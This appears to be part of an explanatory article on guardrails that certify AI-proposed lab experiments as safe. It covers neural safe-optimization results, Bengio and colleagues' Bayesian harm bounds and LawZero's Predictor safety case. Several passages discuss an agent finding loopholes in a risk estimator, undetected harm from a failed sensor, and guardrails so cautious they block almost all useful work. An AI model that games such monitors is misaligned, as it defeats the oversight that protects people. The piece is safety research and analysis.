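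The tests covered two artificial functions, data on a rocket booster and an engine, and a high-pressure fluid system with seven inputs. On all five, more than 95% of the network's choices were safe. The network learned about as well as the Gaussian-process methods, though slightly worse on one artificial function and the fluid system. It was 10 to 600 times faster, and on the fluid system each choice took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for a fast Gaussian-process method. These results are good evidence that training on simulations can carry over to real data, although the researchers centred the simulated length scales for the fluid system on a plausible value for it.

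PFNs did less well as surrogates. Li and colleagues modelled both the function and the safety limit with either a PFN trained on their simulations or TabPFN. Both were comparable to Gaussian processes on the booster and engine data, but on the artificial functions they either learned poorly or chose unsafe points. In a separate test without a safety limit, each method had to learn a sine curve from one starting point and 20 points it chose. The error was 0.13 with a Gaussian process, 0.33 with random choices, 0.85 with the PFN and 1.04 with TabPFN. Li and colleagues measured the error by fitting a Gaussian process to the collected data, so the PFNs did badly probably because their uncertainty estimates led them to choose uninformative points. On a two-dimensional function, TabPFN's error was 0.22, almost as low as the Gaussian process's 0.19.

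Even the successful network has two drawbacks for the flask. If each run carried an independent 5% risk of an accident, the chance of completing 200 runs without one would be 0.0035%. The network also outputs an experiment without a probability, so the chemist can't use it to check a protocol proposed by another AI system. Li and colleagues offer no theoretical safety guarantee, and argue that the guarantees of older methods assume well-chosen Gaussian-process settings, which real applications rarely have.

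### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what a certifier could guarantee if it had the exact posterior. In this framework, a theory gives a full probabilistic account of how the observations arise and a probability of harm for each proposed action. Harm is a binary event, such as the flask passing 80 °C. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

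The problem is like choosing a risk estimate from a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. The average of their estimates can be too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate is never too low, but it may come from a theory that the data have almost ruled out. The solution is to use the estimate from the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible.

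Suppose the three theories of the flask give these chances of overheating for a new protocol.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of overheating | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side reaction | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Mild side reaction | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Strong side reaction | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

The weighted average is 5.8%. If the chemist accepts risks up to 10%, a certifier that uses the average passes the protocol. The first rule in the paper instead picks the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of overheating, and uses that theory's chance of overheating as the bound. Here the rule picks the strong side reaction, so the bound is 90% and the certifier rejects the protocol. If further runs changed the weights to 80%, 19.5% and 0.5%, the rule would pick the mild side reaction, and the protocol would pass with a bound of 5%.

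The guarantee for this rule assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.), that the theories can be listed, that no two of them predict the same distribution of observations, and that the true theory has a prior weight above zero. The true theory then almost surely ends up with the highest posterior weight and stays there. Let w and h be the weight and chance of harm of the true theory, and w′ and h′ those of the theory that the rule picks. Once w is the highest weight,

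w·h′ ≥ w′·h′ ≥ w·h,

so h′ ≥ h, and the bound is valid.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the proof applies only after the true theory has become the most probable, and nobody can tell when that happens. By then the chemist could simply use that theory's estimate, which would be exact. Caution matters most before that point, when the theorem guarantees nothing. In the second case, the 5% bound would be far too low if the strong side reaction were real.

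The requirement that theories predict different observations also excludes the hardest case for a chemist, a side reaction that starts only at temperatures no past run has reached.

### When each experiment depends on the last

The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption and allows different theories to make the same predictions. It still requires a list of theories that includes the true one with positive prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.

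The proof treats the inverse of the true theory's weight as the price of a share. If the true theory generates the data, Bayes' rule implies that this price does not rise on average, so an investor who buys at the start and sells later cannot make a profit on average. The price therefore has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If the chance were higher, the investor could make a profit on average by selling when the price reached that level.

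The certifier therefore ranks the theories by weight and keeps as plausible each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories assigns. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every protocol and every round at once.

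In the table, the theory with no side reaction always stays in the set. The theory with a mild side reaction has 25/95, or 26%, of the total weight of the theories ranked at or above it, and the theory with a strong one has 5%.

| Setting | Theories kept | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| α below 5% | All three | 90% |
| α between 5% and 26% | None and mild | 5% |
| α above 26% | None | 0.1% |

If each theory had a prior weight of one third, a guarantee with δ = 5% would require α below 1.7%. The set then includes the strong side reaction, so the certifier rejects the protocol. With α = 10% the certifier would accept it, but the theorem would limit the failure probability only to about 30%. A simpler version of the bound divides the largest product in the table by δ times the prior weight. That gives 270% here, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

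This is close to what a whole-run certificate needs, because the program may use past readings to choose each experiment. The remaining risk still adds up over a campaign, so to keep the chance of any accident in 200 runs to 5%, the chemist could set δ to 2.5% and accept only protocols with a bound of at most 0.0125%.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known features that are either 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have equal prior weight. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, set to the expected average reward of the best arm.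 An episode ends after an explosion, after 25 pulls, or when the guardrail rejects every arm. The most profitable actions are therefore also the most dangerous, as in the flask when hotter runs give better yields.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared both rules with a guardrail based on the average risk and one that used the true theory.

- Knowing the true theory gave almost no explosions when the tolerated risk per pull was small. At a tolerance of 10% explosions were common, which is unsurprising because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing one.
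- The guardrail based on the average risk had no explosions at small tolerances. At larger ones it had many, and it generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
- With α close to 0, the second rule rejected almost every action, so it had few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1 it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it behaved much like the average, sometimes with both lower rewards and more explosions.
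- The i.i.d. rule, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as cautious as the second rule with a low α.

The true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. The moderate values of α that let the program earn a reasonable reward are therefore heuristics, much like β = 2 in SafeOpt.

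A second measurement shows that averages over all actions can mislead. When α was large, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but this good overall result came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound with a large α was usually too low.

### More computing power without more data

The program could calculate the posterior exactly for the slot machine, but with realistic theories it would need an amortized network to estimate the posterior. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can converge to the true posterior with more computing power alone. Safety bounds could then get tighter as AI systems become more powerful.

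The claim rests on the fact that the prior and the data fully determine the posterior, just as an equation determines its solution. A larger network or longer training approximates the posterior better. This reduces the error from imperfect training, and can reduce the error from unfamiliar inputs if the extra computation goes into broader simulations, but it doesn't correct a wrong prior.

More computation does not narrow the posterior itself. In the first table of theories, unlimited computing power would yield weights of exactly 70%, 25% and 5%, and the protocol would still fail. Only an experiment that distinguishes the theories, such as a small test in a calorimeter, could change that. If the network had previously missed the strong side reaction, the extra computation would turn an acceptance into a rejection. So the claim is right about confident mistakes, but a laboratory should not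 expect more computing power alone to increase the number of experiments it can safely run.

### LawZero's safety case

LawZero's 2026 safety case concerns the network that would estimate these probabilities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the basic idea as getting safety from honesty. Bengio and colleagues call the network the Predictor, and it would approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the network learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it. Training would also never reward an answer for its effects on the world.

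Separate code would query the Predictor and apply the guardrail, which compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, both as log-odds. Log-odds emphasize relative changes in small risks. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by 2.31, while raising it from 10% to 50% increases them by 2.20. A threshold of 2.25 would block an answer that caused the first increase but allow one that caused the second, so a laboratory would probably want a limit on the absolute risk as well.

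The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof sorts randomly initialized Predictors into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, for a chatbot to harm 100 users, the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make all 10,000. The theorem does not assume independence, so this figure is only an illustration.

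The flask is different because one wrong approval can cause an accident. With the same 1% figure, one Predictor in a hundred would make that mistake, and coordination would provide no protection. The theorem is therefore least helpful for the one-off honest mistakes that an experimental certifier most needs to avoid. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes these mistakes from the safety case.

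The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, not by the real world. If the data and prior make azides look harmless, a Predictor that agrees with the posterior counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be adequate, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk.

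In practice, neither C nor R can be computed directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The paper specifies what the system must do but does not give a complete algorithm for labelling claims and facts, and it leaves empirical tests to future work.

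*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. The safety case's answer is that training on a fixed dataset gives the Predictor no reward for steering events, so any dangerous pattern would have to arise by accident. This removes one clear cause of hidden goals but does not establish that C is small, because training could still favour dangerous Predictors through some feature that happens to correlate with them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and assume a limit on C.

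### When the true theory is missing

The harm bound fails if the true theory has no prior weight. Suppose a protocol overheats in half of all runs, but the certifier considers only two theories, with rates of 30% and 70%. If 45 of the first 100 runs overheat, the odds in favour of the 30% theory are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The first rule then gives a bound of 30%, below the true rate of 50%. The 2024 paper uses an example of this kind to show that the posterior need not converge. With more runs, the two wrong theories keep alternating as the more probable one.

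The safety case addresses this by allowing theories of any form that people can express in language, mathematics or computer code. In an earlier essay, Bengio suggests a prior of 2^−L for a theory that takes L bits to describe, which favours simple theories but excludes none.

A broad prior makes the bound much more conservative. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior weight is about 8 × 10^−31, and a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α below about 4 × 10^−32. Suppose each run multiplies the odds against a wrong theory by about 1.1. Removing a false alarm that started out as plausible as the truth would then take about 720 runs, compared with about 41 when there were only three theories. The chemist also doesn't know how long the true theory is, so she would have to guess a limit, much as SafeOpt's users guess a norm. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds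 that need only partial theories, such as an account of one way the flask could overheat.

### Defining harm and trusting the estimate

Harm is easy to define for the flask but hard to define for a request such as "do nothing dangerous". Bengio and colleagues propose stating the limit in ordinary language and letting the posterior cover several interpretations, so that an interpretation under which an action is harmful counts against that action. According to the safety case, a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but the definition need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the Predictor's training.

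Even a simple definition of harm depends on the measurement. If the thermometer slips out of the liquid, the flask can overheat while the reading stays low. The theories "the flask overheated" and "the thermometer recorded overheating" make the same predictions until the thermometer fails, so data collected before then cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the second rule very probably keeps both. The certifier could then avoid actions that would disable the thermometer, if the true theory counts disabling it as harm.

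The bound also assumes an exact posterior. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list the effect of estimation error as an open problem and ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. The safety case recommends wider margins and withholding answers when the error may be large. It proves that the share of overconfident answers approaches zero as training increases, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior for the kinds of questions users ask. After any finite amount of training, some rare questions could still receive overconfident answers, and an optimizer that proposes millions of protocols may well find them.

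Finally, a certifier may keep so many pessimistic theories that it blocks nearly everything, as the second rule did in the slot machine example. Bengio and colleagues do not bound how much useful activity this would prevent. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to give the system evidence against overly pessimistic theories. In the flask example, the chemist's years of slow, dilute additions could provide such evidence, but only against theories that predict harm under those conditions.
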